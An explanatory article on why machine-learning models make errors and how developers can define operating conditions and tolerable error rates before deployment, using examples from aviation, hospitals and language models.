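# Uncertain outputs in machine learning and how to establish a model's limits before deployment

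## Why a machine-learning model's outputs are uncertain

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples, instead of having a programmer write down the steps that turn an input into an output. A developer collects inputs paired with their answers, and an algorithm searches for a mathematical rule, called the model, that reproduces those answers. Hospitals use models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, carmakers use them to recognise road signs, and chatbots run on models of text. All of these models get some inputs wrong, and some of their mistakes would remain however well the developer built them.

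Anyone deploying a machine-learning model has to find out beforehand how often it will be wrong, and in which conditions. With ordinary software, an engineer can read the rules and check them against a specification. Kläs (2018) points out in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that this is mostly impossible for a machine-learning model. An algorithm has generalised the model's behaviour from a sample, so the developer can specify only part of what it should do, and people can rarely follow its inner structure. Developers therefore have to rely largely on testing, which gives results as probabilities.

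### Fitting a model and testing it

To build a model that recognises traffic signs, a developer might gather 50,000 photographs and pay people to label each one with the sign it shows. The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large neural network, a formula made of many layers of simple calculations, has billions of them. The parameters start with random values, so the outputs are useless at first. The fitting algorithm runs photographs through the formula, compares the outputs with the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the outputs less wrong. It repeats this many thousands of times, until the outputs agree with most of the labels. This process is called training, and the photographs used in it are the training data.

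Matching the training labels proves little, because a formula with enough parameters can reproduce the label of every training photograph and still fail on the next one, which developers call overfitting. Developers therefore split the collection before training starts. For example, they might use 40,000 photographs for training and another 5,000, the validation data, to choose between versions of the model, such as a bigger or smaller formula or a longer or shorter training run. The remaining 5,000 are the test data, which they don't use until the choices are final. A developer who tries a hundred versions and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes on the validation photographs has partly selected for luck, so that version's validation score will overstate its accuracy. Its test score doesn't have this bias because the test data played no part in the selection.

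The test estimates the error rate, the share of inputs on which the model's output is wrong. An error rate is defined only for a particular distribution, which is how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, occurs in a given setting. An error rate of 2% on photographs from German motorways in summer therefore cannot be assumed to hold in a Norwegian winter without further evidence.

### Why a fixed model has a probability of failure

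Most classifiers do not change after training and contain no randomness, so the same photograph always produces the same answer, right or wrong. It is therefore not obvious what a probability of failure could mean for such a model, and aviation has long avoided the idea for software. A pump fails at some average rate, and aircraft engineers set a limit on that rate. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the prevailing guidelines for software deliberately leave out failure probabilities and instead require a rigorous process for finding and correcting development errors.

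Pai's answer is that chance enters through the inputs. The model is fixed, but the world decides which inputs reach it, and they arrive with certain frequencies. Write Pr(x) for the probability that input x occurs, and let w(x) be 1 if the model's output on x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

Probability of failure = sum over all x of w(x) × Pr(x)

A model's probability of failure is the sum of the frequencies of all the inputs on which it fails. Pai works with a camera system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft when it nears a No Entry sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the images of such signs show them clearly, 20% show them in rain, 9% show them against a low sun and 1% show them half covered by snow. If the detector always finds the sign in clear images and in rain, but never against a low sun or under snow, its probability of failure is 0.09 + 0.01, or 10%. At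 an airport further north, where low sun makes up 18% of the images and snow 7%, the same detector would fail on 25%.

Real images do not fall into four kinds, and Pai notes that the process that generates them may be unknown, so nobody can calculate the sum exactly. Theory can at best put a probabilistic bound on it. The formula still defines the quantity a test has to estimate. It also implies that running the detector again on the same image gains nothing, because w(x) will not have changed.

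### Language models can answer differently each time

Running a language model a second time on the same question can give a better or worse answer, because the output depends partly on chance. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often, and lowering it sharpens them. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same text.

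Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting and found distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, both small and now old models. Much of the variation was in wording, since the outputs for one prompt still shared most of their words. Altering the prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 nearly every run produced a new text.

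*GYROval* (2026) reports the same effect in a larger, open-weight model. The company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They varied because the servers process many users' requests in batches, and the arithmetic for one request can come out very slightly differently depending on what else is in the batch. When the company switched to calculation routines that give the same result for any batch, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the system's throughput fell by about a third. Companies that offer models over the internet do not currently guarantee identical outputs, and Anthropic warns customers in its documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

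These numerical differences are tiny and usually have no effect. They matter when two tokens have almost the same probability, because a small disturbance can then swap their order, and every later token depends on the one chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this disturbance in the token probabilities and found similar levels across models. Short answers are less exposed because they contain fewer tokens. A developer who asks for a one-word classification at temperature zero can therefore expect it to be fairly stable, though *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models (language models that write out intermediate steps before answering) do not accept a temperature of zero. Temperature affects the consistency of even short labels. In two labelling tasks that *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) gave to Mistral Large, raising the temperature from 0 to 1.5 reduced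 consistency between runs from 0.973 to 0.828 in one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 in the other.

Pai's sum covers all this if w(x) is changed from 0 or 1 to the share of runs in which a language model's output on x is wrong. Setting the temperature to zero pushes that share back towards 0 or 1 without necessarily lowering the total. The model will probably then get a yes-or-no question right every time if it previously got it wrong in three runs out of ten, and wrong every time if it previously got it wrong in seven out of ten. Repeatable output is convenient for debugging, but it is not evidence of a lower error rate.

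### The error that no model can remove

Even with unlimited data, perfect labels and an unlimitedly flexible formula, a model would still make mistakes wherever the input does not determine the answer. For example, if two patients have identical readings but only one deteriorates overnight, the model must give both the same prediction, so a yes-or-no answer will be wrong for one of them.

Let p be the probability that the correct answer is "yes" given the input. The best any model can do is to give the more probable answer, and it will then be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The irreducible error is the average of this over the distribution:

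Irreducible error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any model can achieve with a given set of inputs. In a hypothetical example, a hospital model uses patients' readings to predict whether they will deteriorate overnight. For 80% of patients, the readings indicate a 0.02 probability of deterioration. For the other 20%, the readings are less clear and the probability is 0.4. The best possible model would predict no deterioration for either group, so it would be wrong for 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.096, or 9.6% of patients. More records or a better algorithm using the same readings would not lower this rate.

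A new input can. Imagine a blood test for the unclear group which comes back positive for half of them, and suppose that p is 0.75 after a positive result and 0.05 after a negative one. (The average is still 0.4, as it must be.) Per 1,000 patients the count changes like this:

| Inputs available | Group | Patients | p | Best answer | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings only | Clear picture | 800 | 0.02 | No | 16 |
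| Readings only | Unclear picture | 200 | 0.40 | No | 80 |
| | **Total** | **1,000** | | | **96** |
| Readings and blood test | Clear picture | 800 | 0.02 | No | 16 |
| Readings and blood test | Unclear, test negative | 100 | 0.05 | No | 5 |
| Readings and blood test | Unclear, test positive | 100 | 0.75 | Yes | 25 |
| | **Total** | **1,000** | | | **46** |

The blood test reduces the lowest possible error rate from 9.6% to 4.6%. Without the test (upper half of the table), the model with the lowest possible error rate answers "no" for every patient and misses all 96 who deteriorate. An error rate gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, although a hospital would not.

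An additional input can never raise the floor, because a model can ignore it, but it lowers the floor only if it changes which answer is more probable for some of the inputs. If the blood test had split the unclear group into halves with p at 0.3 and 0.5, "no" would still have been at least as probable as "yes" in both halves, and the average of min(p, 1 − p) in that group would still be 0.4. The missing variable may be a whole sensor. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of colour missing from black-and-white images, and of radar or lidar (distance measurement by laser) missing from a self-driving car's data.

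An extra input variable can lower the minimum possible error but increase the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a plot of two classes of points. The classes overlap along one variable, and adding a second separates them. But the same number of points now has to cover a plane instead of a line, which leaves large parts of the plane empty. On a small dataset, the actual error rate can therefore go up. A developer who adds a sensor will usually have to collect more data with it.

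In a real project, nobody knows p or, therefore, the floor, the lowest achievable error. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2024), in *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier*, treat this as the central difficulty, because a developer who doesn't know the best achievable performance cannot tell whether a model has reached it. Researchers have tried to estimate the floor from soft labels, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that record how likely each answer is, but the estimates can be badly wrong. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case in which an earlier method put the floor above the test error of an existing image classifier, which would mean that the classifier had outperformed the best possible one. It is therefore fair to ask for evidence when a developer says that the remaining 10%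 of errors is irreducible.

### The sources of error that a developer can reduce

Everything above the floor is in principle removable. For models that predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the split has an exact form. Imagine that the developer could draw a fresh training set many times over and fit a new model to each. For one given input x these models would make somewhat different predictions. Averaged over all the training sets and outcomes, the squared error at x is

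Expected squared error = noise + variance + bias²

Noise is the spread of the true outcome around its mean for a given input x, and it does not depend on the model. Variance is the spread of the model's predictions at x across different training sets. Bias is the difference between the average of those predictions and the true mean.

Too little training data causes variance, meaning that a model's outputs depend on which records happened to be collected. Ten records of patients with a certain combination of readings might, by chance, include two deteriorations or six, and a model fitted to them will reflect that chance. More records of the same kind reduce the variance.

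An unsuitable model produces bias. If the true relation is a curve and the model can only draw straight lines, no number of examples will make the line fit. A more flexible model removes this fault but risks more variance, and Kläs describes model development as a search for the balance between the two. This account needs qualifying for modern neural networks, many of which predict well despite having far more parameters than training examples. Gruber and colleagues say that this is not yet fully understood. They also cite a standard textbook's point that bias and variance generally cannot be computed for a real dataset because the true mean is unknown, so the bias-variance decomposition is more useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model than for measuring it.

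A model learns mistakes from wrong labels in its training data. Wrong labels in the test data also distort the measured error rate, because a correct output counts as an error when its label is wrong. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a flawless model would have a measured error rate of 3%.

Input quality is a source of uncertainty separate from the model. A sign recogniser that does well on sharp daylight photographs will do worse when the image is dark, blurred or low-resolution. Kläs points out that many fitting methods discard information about an image's resolution because it does not help identify the sign. Yet someone deciding how far to rely on the output would need that information.

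The last source of uncertainty is use outside the intended scope. A model tested on German traffic signs and then used on American roads may fail for reasons that no German test could have revealed. The same can happen to a model that stays in Germany, because conditions change after testing. According to Kläs, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone. Because test data always come from the past, he considers such drift unavoidable in the long run for most models.

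Kläs and his co-author A. M. Vollmer had earlier arranged these sources in three layers, like an onion. Model fit, at the core, is the model's error under good conditions, including bias, variance and irreducible error. Data quality is the additional uncertainty from applying the model to poor inputs. Scope compliance, the outermost layer, concerns how likely the model is to be currently working on the kind of case it was built for. Wrong labels have no obvious place in the scheme, though their effect on training belongs with model fit.

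The grouping is useful because each layer calls for different work. Developers can assess model fit from ordinary test results. To assess data quality, they have to examine how errors vary within the test data, for example from sharp images to blurred ones. Neither method covers scope compliance, since a test set contains only what somebody chose to put in it. Scope compliance requires a written statement of the scope and some monitoring in operation. The layers do not show which errors further effort could remove, because the core contains both removable and irreducible error. Researchers use another pair of terms for that distinction.

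### Chance or missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* for dice, is uncertainty that people attribute to chance or noise in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, is uncertainty they attribute to what the model or its developer does not know. Both words come from the study of probability, where they distinguished a stable frequency from a degree of belief. Engineers used them for models long before machine-learning researchers did. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) became the standard introduction for the field.

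In the hospital example, a p of 0.4 expresses aleatoric uncertainty because the readings don't determine the outcome. If the hospital has seen only ten such patients and cannot tell whether p is 0.2 or 0.6, its uncertainty about p is epistemic. More precisely, Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the input, and epistemic uncertainty as all remaining uncertainty.

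Distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps a developer decide where to spend money. Collecting more records helps reduce epistemic uncertainty, whereas for aleatoric uncertainty the developer has to add a new sensor or accept the uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues report from earlier work that when a developer can afford to label only some of the available examples, choosing those with high epistemic uncertainty improves the model more than choosing at random, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty does not help.

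Hardly anyone disputes that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moves when the inputs or the model change. A coin toss is a standard example of chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact position and spin could predict how it lands. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes this as aleatoric uncertainty turning into epistemic. The blood test had the same effect for the unclear patients. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that what a simple model treats as noise may be structure that a richer model can track. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the boundary is "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". The distinction is still usable, but a claim about aleatoric uncertainty has to come with a list of the inputs.

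A more serious criticism is that definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another even when the inputs and model are fixed. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example in which training has left only two hypotheses, that the answer to an input is certainly "yes" or that it is certainly "no". Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree, so they would put it at its maximum here. Others measure it by how many hypotheses remain, so they would put it close to zero, because training has ruled out all the others. A third definition depends on how much training data lay near the input, which the example does not specify.

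A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. For a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the disagreement measure gives one bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty. For a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the total is also one bit, but only about 0.28 bits are epistemic. A researcher who counts hypotheses would instead assign more epistemic uncertainty to the second coin, because its bias has infinitely many possible values and the first coin's has only two.

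Kirchhof and colleagues find a similar disagreement about fitting a straight line to a curve. The line's error persists however much data is added. Some researchers therefore call it aleatoric, meaning the uncertainty that remains with the best model of the chosen type. Others call it epistemic because a curved model would remove it. The label matters in practice because a team that considers the error aleatoric has little reason to look for a better model.

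Kirchhof and colleagues also report measurements in which common methods for estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately gave almost the same ranking of inputs, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is a problem for anyone who hopes to measure the two separately today. It is weaker evidence against the concepts themselves because, as they acknowledge, poor estimators would produce the same pattern even if the concepts were sound. Their argument against the distinction is most persuasive for chatbots. A user's vague question looks irreducibly ambiguous until the system asks what the user meant, and then the ambiguity disappears. Whether the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what the system may do next, which neither definition mentions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also proves that some uncertainty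 can be removed only by data from a different source, and the two categories have no proper place for it.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all these meanings. They propose starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss each possible mistake would cause. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, given current beliefs. If every mistake in a yes-or-no question has a loss of 1, this is min(p, 1 − p), the same expression that gave the irreducible error. The uncertainty changes with the losses. For a patient with p = 0.4, if a missed deterioration has a loss of 5 and a false alarm a loss of 1, answering "no" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2, and answering "yes" has one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The best action has switched from "no"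 to "yes", and the uncertainty has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

On this account, the reducible part is the amount by which further data is expected to lower that loss, and the irreducible part is what would remain after unlimited data from the given source. This definition is cleaner than the older ones and requires the developer to specify the data and the decision. However, Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the whole calculation rests on the model's beliefs, which may be false. A model can have very little uncertainty in this sense and still be wrong most of the time, which only a comparison with real outcomes will reveal.

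Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defended the distinction in a 2026 reply, calling it "meaningful and indispensable" for machine learning in the title. According to Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, the reply argues that the distinction is sound and that the difficulties come from the limitations of current mathematical frameworks. Alamri, Caprio and Brown themselves derive many of the competing measures from a single formula by varying the loss, so two researchers who disagree about the amount of epistemic uncertainty may simply have chosen different losses.

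That explains much of the disagreement, but not the case of the two coins. Under every loss of the kind that Alamri and colleagues consider, the coin with two heads or two tails has more epistemic uncertainty than the coin of unknown bias, so the definition that counts hypotheses still conflicts with the others. They would answer that the counting definition should be given up. That seems right for someone deciding whether to rely on an output, because two remaining hypotheses that give opposite answers are no reason to trust it. The defence also works well in the ordinary case of a fixed list of inputs, a fixed type of model and a known decision, where the question of whether more data of the same kind would help has a definite answer, even if it is hard to obtain. A developer who reports that part of an error is irreducible should state the inputs, the type of model and the decision, since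 changing any of them can make the claim false.

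## Stating the operating conditions and the error rate that can be tolerated

A developer cannot judge an error rate without knowing which conditions it applies to and how many errors the users can accept. The detector of No Entry signs in the previous section failed on 10% of images at one airport and 25% at another. A 10% error rate may be acceptable if the detector only gives an attentive pilot a second warning, but it is far too high if nothing else keeps the aircraft off a road. Developers should write down both the conditions and the tolerance before they test, because anyone who sets them afterwards can pick ones that the model already meets.

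### Intended conditions and actual conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to work. The term comes from the car industry, where an ODD might restrict an automated driving system to motorways in dry weather. The target operational domain is the set of conditions the system will actually encounter.

The operational design domain (ODD) and the target operational domain often overlap only in part. Suppose the ODD of the sign detector covers taxiing by day, in dry weather or rain, at temperatures from −10 to 45 °C. At a northern airport in winter, 80% of taxi operations might fall within those limits, while the other 20% take place at night or in snow. The airport also never gets near 45 °C, so part of the ODD lies outside the target operational domain.

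If tests inside the ODD give an error rate of 2%, that figure applies only to the 80%. The error rate in the other 20% hasn't been measured, so the rate for the whole airport could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%. The developer can extend the ODD to night and snow and test the model there, or the airline can tell crews not to use the system in those conditions. Including hot days that don't occur at this airport does no harm, but testing for them cost money without benefiting the airport.

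Aviation documents use the same words differently. The *Concept Paper* that sets out the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 expectations for machine learning calls the conditions of the whole system the "operational domain". It uses "operational design domain" (ODD) for a more detailed description of the inputs to the model inside that system. "Model-level ODD" is a clearer name for that description.

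### Writing an ODD

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for writing both descriptions. The developer first describes who will use the system, for which tasks, and what happens step by step in typical situations. These should include some in which the system is outside its intended conditions, to show what users do then.

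The developer then goes through the situations and lists everything that could affect the system. It helps to look separately at fixed surroundings, such as buildings, the environment, such as weather and radio links, and moving things, including the aircraft itself. Each item gets a row in a table with a range, a unit and the word "include" or "exclude". "Exclude" means that nobody may operate the system in that condition. The developer treats anything missing from the table as having no effect, and has to check that this is true. Finally, experts compare the table with industry standards and with the described situations, since a newly found condition may require a new situation.

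Pai would also include abnormal inputs and a dirty lens in the ODD. On this view, if slight disturbances in the image make a detector fail, its ODD is inadequately described. A developer who accepts this cannot dismiss such failures as out of scope.

A serious weakness of a table of ranges is that it includes every combination of the conditions it lists. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot make one range depend on another. This matters for Pai's aircraft, which taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) and whose camera system has to recognise a sign from at most 85 metres away. At that speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 66 metres to stop.

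Suppose that a wet surface halves the braking. The aircraft then needs 86 metres to stop and will pass the sign even if the system recognises it at once. At 20 knots on the same surface, it would stop within 50 metres. A table that includes both wet surfaces and speeds up to 30 knots therefore permits a combination in which the warning comes too late. The developer has to add a rule, such as a limit of 20 knots on wet surfaces, or write a separate table for each kind of surface.

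### Translating the conditions into properties of the input

A model receives numbers from a sensor, and EASA considers a description of the whole system too coarse for choosing the model's training data. The developer therefore has to work out how each operating condition affects the model's input. For a camera, rain and dusk reduce contrast and brightness, and higher speed increases blur. Distance changes an object's size in pixels, which also depends on the camera. At 85 metres, a sign one metre wide might span about 20 pixels with one camera and 10 with another that has half the resolution.

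Werner and colleagues carry out this translation for an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One of its models gives only vertical advice, to climb or descend. These are some of the entries in the two tables:

| Condition | Whole system | Model for vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 feet for each aircraft | Difference between the aircraft of up to 10,000 feet either way |
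| Latitude and longitude | Anywhere | Left out |
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Left out |
| Climb or descent rate | Up to 5,000 feet per minute | The same |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds |
| Error in satellite position | Not listed | None |

The model-level table omits absolute altitude because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft affects the advice. The limit of 10,000 feet follows from other rows, since two aircraft approaching each other at 5,000 feet per minute each close that gap in 60 seconds. The table also has columns for the sensor that supplies each value and for how often each value occurs. The frequency column is still mostly empty because the developers can fill it in only after collecting the data. Some conditions, such as the weather in a photograph, have no sensor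 of their own, but developers still have to record them during data collection so that they can check later whether the dataset contains enough rain.

An earlier European research project described a similar collision-avoidance model with six numerical ranges, while Werner and colleagues list 16 conditions for their model for horizontal advice. One of the added conditions, that the other aircraft must be an aeroplane, excludes encounters with helicopters, which would otherwise fit the description.

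A detailed table can still be unrealistic. This ODD sets the pilot's reaction time at 0 seconds, so, taken literally, it excludes every real flight. Werner and colleagues took the value from earlier research, and they note that a system that allows for a delay has to give its advice earlier. The value is acceptable in a demonstration of the method, but in a real project it would mean that the developers had tested the model for a target operational domain that does not exist.

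Even a careful translation leaves boundaries that do not match. A clear day is within the sign detector's ODD, but low sun reflected from the tarmac can produce an image brighter than any in the model-level ODD. Light snow is outside the ODD, yet it can produce an image with ordinary brightness and contrast. Monitoring the ODD in use is therefore difficult, because image brightness does not establish whether the aircraft is in permitted conditions, and a weather report does not establish whether the model can handle the image.

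The model-level ODD may deliberately be wider than the system's ODD. Werner and colleagues start by defining it as a subset of the system's conditions, but note that training on a broader range can make a model perform better and more consistently. For example, a sign detector might learn from photographs taken in snow even though crews are not allowed to use it in snow. This training does not extend the system's ODD to snow, which would also require testing the whole system in those conditions.

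### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts can usually name the relevant conditions, but they find it much harder to state how the conditions depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose working backwards from records of past operation. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per condition, such as speed and altitude. The method surrounds each point with a bell-shaped function a, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new combination of conditions, it then combines the values from all N points:

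Affinity = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × ... × (1 − a_N)

If only two points are near and their functions have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A combination belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the records set aside for this purpose, such as 10%, falls outside the ODD. If the developer also has points known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby functions until the affinity at those points is low enough.

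Christensen and colleagues tried this on the same kind of collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical advice and 385,925 for horizontal advice. The true ODD was known, so they could check the result on a million test points for each. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true ODD. However, with the threshold set for 10%, it rejected 41% of the test points inside the vertical ODD and 54% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of either.

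A simpler way to draw a boundary around data is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. It handles dependencies badly because it fills in any gaps between the points. When the researchers left a region out of the vertical ODD, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points from that region, while their method accepted 4.2%. Giving their method points from the excluded region reduced its error rate to 0.55%.

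The method therefore captures dependencies that a table misses, but it finds where the data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. If pilots have often taxied too fast in the wet, the derived ODD will include that combination, and it will exclude safe conditions that nobody recorded. The result is closer to a description of part of the target operational domain than to a statement of intended conditions.

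A developer who derives the ODD from a dataset and then checks whether that dataset covers it is reasoning in a circle, because the check will pass no matter what the dataset lacks. Werner and colleagues found EASA's text unclear on whether developers may define the model-level ODD from collected data, so they derived theirs from the system's requirements. Christensen, who also worked on that paper, and his colleagues offer their own method as a supplement to expert knowledge. It seems most useful for finding combinations that the experts forgot.

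### From a safety target to a permitted error rate

Once the conditions are fixed, the developer needs to set a maximum tolerable error rate. Pai derives one for the sign detector from the harm a failure could do. Aviation regulators sort failures by severity and set a maximum probability for each class. A failure of the warning counts as minor because the pilots look out for the signs anyway and the system only adds protection. Minor failures may occur with a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

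Several components could cause the failure, so each gets only part of this allowance. Engineers divide it with a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can lead to a particular system failure. In an earlier safety assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues had allotted 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs, then halved the figure because they assumed that an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. Pai keeps the result, so the system may miss a No Entry sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

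No image recogniser is likely to be that reliable on a single image, but the system evaluates 12. The aircraft needs 66 of the 85 metres to stop, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order, so it misses the sign when the model misses it in seven or more.

Let p be the probability that the model misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely, the binomial formula gives

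Probability of missing the sign = sum over m from 7 to 12 of C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ

Here m is the number of missed images, and C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images from the 12. For seven misses, C(12, 7) is 792, so with p = 0.1 the term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The term for eight misses adds 0.000003, and the other terms add almost nothing. The total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the maximum set in the safety target.

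The total reaches 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124, so Pai sets 12.4% as the highest allowed miss rate per image and requires a miss rate of 10% or less in the test. The gap between the two rates allows for the possibility that the test images may have been easier than average, and its size determines how many images the test needs.

The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the rule for combining images. The model could miss 49% of images if one detection were enough for a warning, about 17% if the rule required five, and only about 8% if it required seven. But under a one-detection rule, a single false detection would also trigger a warning, and crews who get many false warnings may stop heeding them. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that leaving them out makes the requirements too optimistic.

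The tolerable error rate also depends on the operational design domain (ODD). At 35 knots instead of 30, the aircraft would need 81 metres to stop. That would leave only 4 metres for recognising the sign, enough for about two images at the same frame rate. The system could then never collect six detections, even if the model's error rate per image stayed the same.

Errors in the derivation can go unnoticed because the result looks plausible. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial, and allowed the model to miss 19% of images with a rule of five detections. By the binomial formula, such a system would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit. Pai considers the justification for their choice weak.

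### When the misses are not independent

The binomial formula treats the 12 images as independent trials. But they were all taken within about 1.2 seconds, so low sun that hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the last. In the extreme case, the model either recognises the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A model that misses 10% of images will then miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

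Much weaker dependence is enough to break the target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sun is low in one approach out of 100 and that the model then misses 60% of images. In all other approaches it misses 9.5%, and within any one approach the misses are independent. The average miss rate is still 10%:

| How the misses occur | Miss rate per image | Signs missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.5 |
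| More often in the 1% of approaches with low sun | 10% | 67 |
| In all 12 images or none | 10% | 1,000 |
| Safety target | | 2 |

Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends the calculation on two grounds. The first is that the model's real behaviour must lie somewhere between always being right and always being wrong, and so do random misses. Pai argues that requirements derived from random misses meet the safety target by construction, and that any model that satisfies the requirements will meet it too. The second is that the formula only sets the requirements. To verify them, the developer must use realistic image sequences, in which the images depend on one another, and may not assume independence again.

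The argument from the two extremes establishes little, because a real detector lies between them but may still do worse than one that misses at random, like the detector in the second row of the table. That detector meets the requirement of 10% per image, yet its failure rate is more than thirty times the safety target. The per-image requirement is also not strictly necessary. A detector that missed exactly every second image would have a miss rate of 50% and still collect six detections every time.

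The defence succeeds only because of its second ground. Pai's list of requirements includes the original target of 2 missed signs in 10,000. A developer who tests that target directly, on whole approaches, will discover any dependence that matters. The 10% figure is then a sensible goal for the people building the model. It becomes dangerous if a supplier tests the model on separate photographs, reports a miss rate of 9% and treats the safety target as met. In a test of the target, the 12 images from one approach count as one trial.

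### Models without a fixed use

The sign detector has one task, and its developers can list the conditions for it. A general-purpose language model can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis or write software, and its provider does not know in advance what users will ask. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the risks of such models are impossible to evaluate without an ODD because the models have too many applications. Khlaaf proposes defining an ODD for each intended use.

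This ODD has different headings from one for a vehicle. It covers the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could arise, the legally protected groups it could harm, and the assets at risk, such as data and money. Assessors go through the combinations and record the hazards they find. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancer on darker skin because its training data under-represent some groups of patients. Each hazard is rated for severity and likelihood, and the developers make changes until the remaining risk is acceptable.

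Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design rather than certify vehicles in general. On this view, insisting on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first would be unproductive. The comparison is convincing for organisations that build a product on such a model. A hospital that uses one to summarise discharge letters, for example, can specify the language, length and type of letter, collect examples and decide which omissions it can tolerate.

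The proposal is much harder to carry out for a public chatbot. The baseline list has 17 fields of application, 8 kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics, which make more than 2,500 combinations. Assessors can skip many of them, but a heading such as "law" still covers everything from parking fines to murder trials. There is also no equivalent of the step from altitude to relative altitude, because no measurable property of a text separates permitted questions from excluded ones. The provider can prohibit uses in its terms, but users may ignore them, and the target operational domain remains whatever people type.

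Khlaaf acknowledges that it is also difficult to determine the tolerable risk of a particular harm, because these models fail in new ways that engineers cannot quantify as they do the failures of control systems. The report leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future research. Without a figure like 2 in 10,000, a developer cannot derive a permitted error rate for the model.

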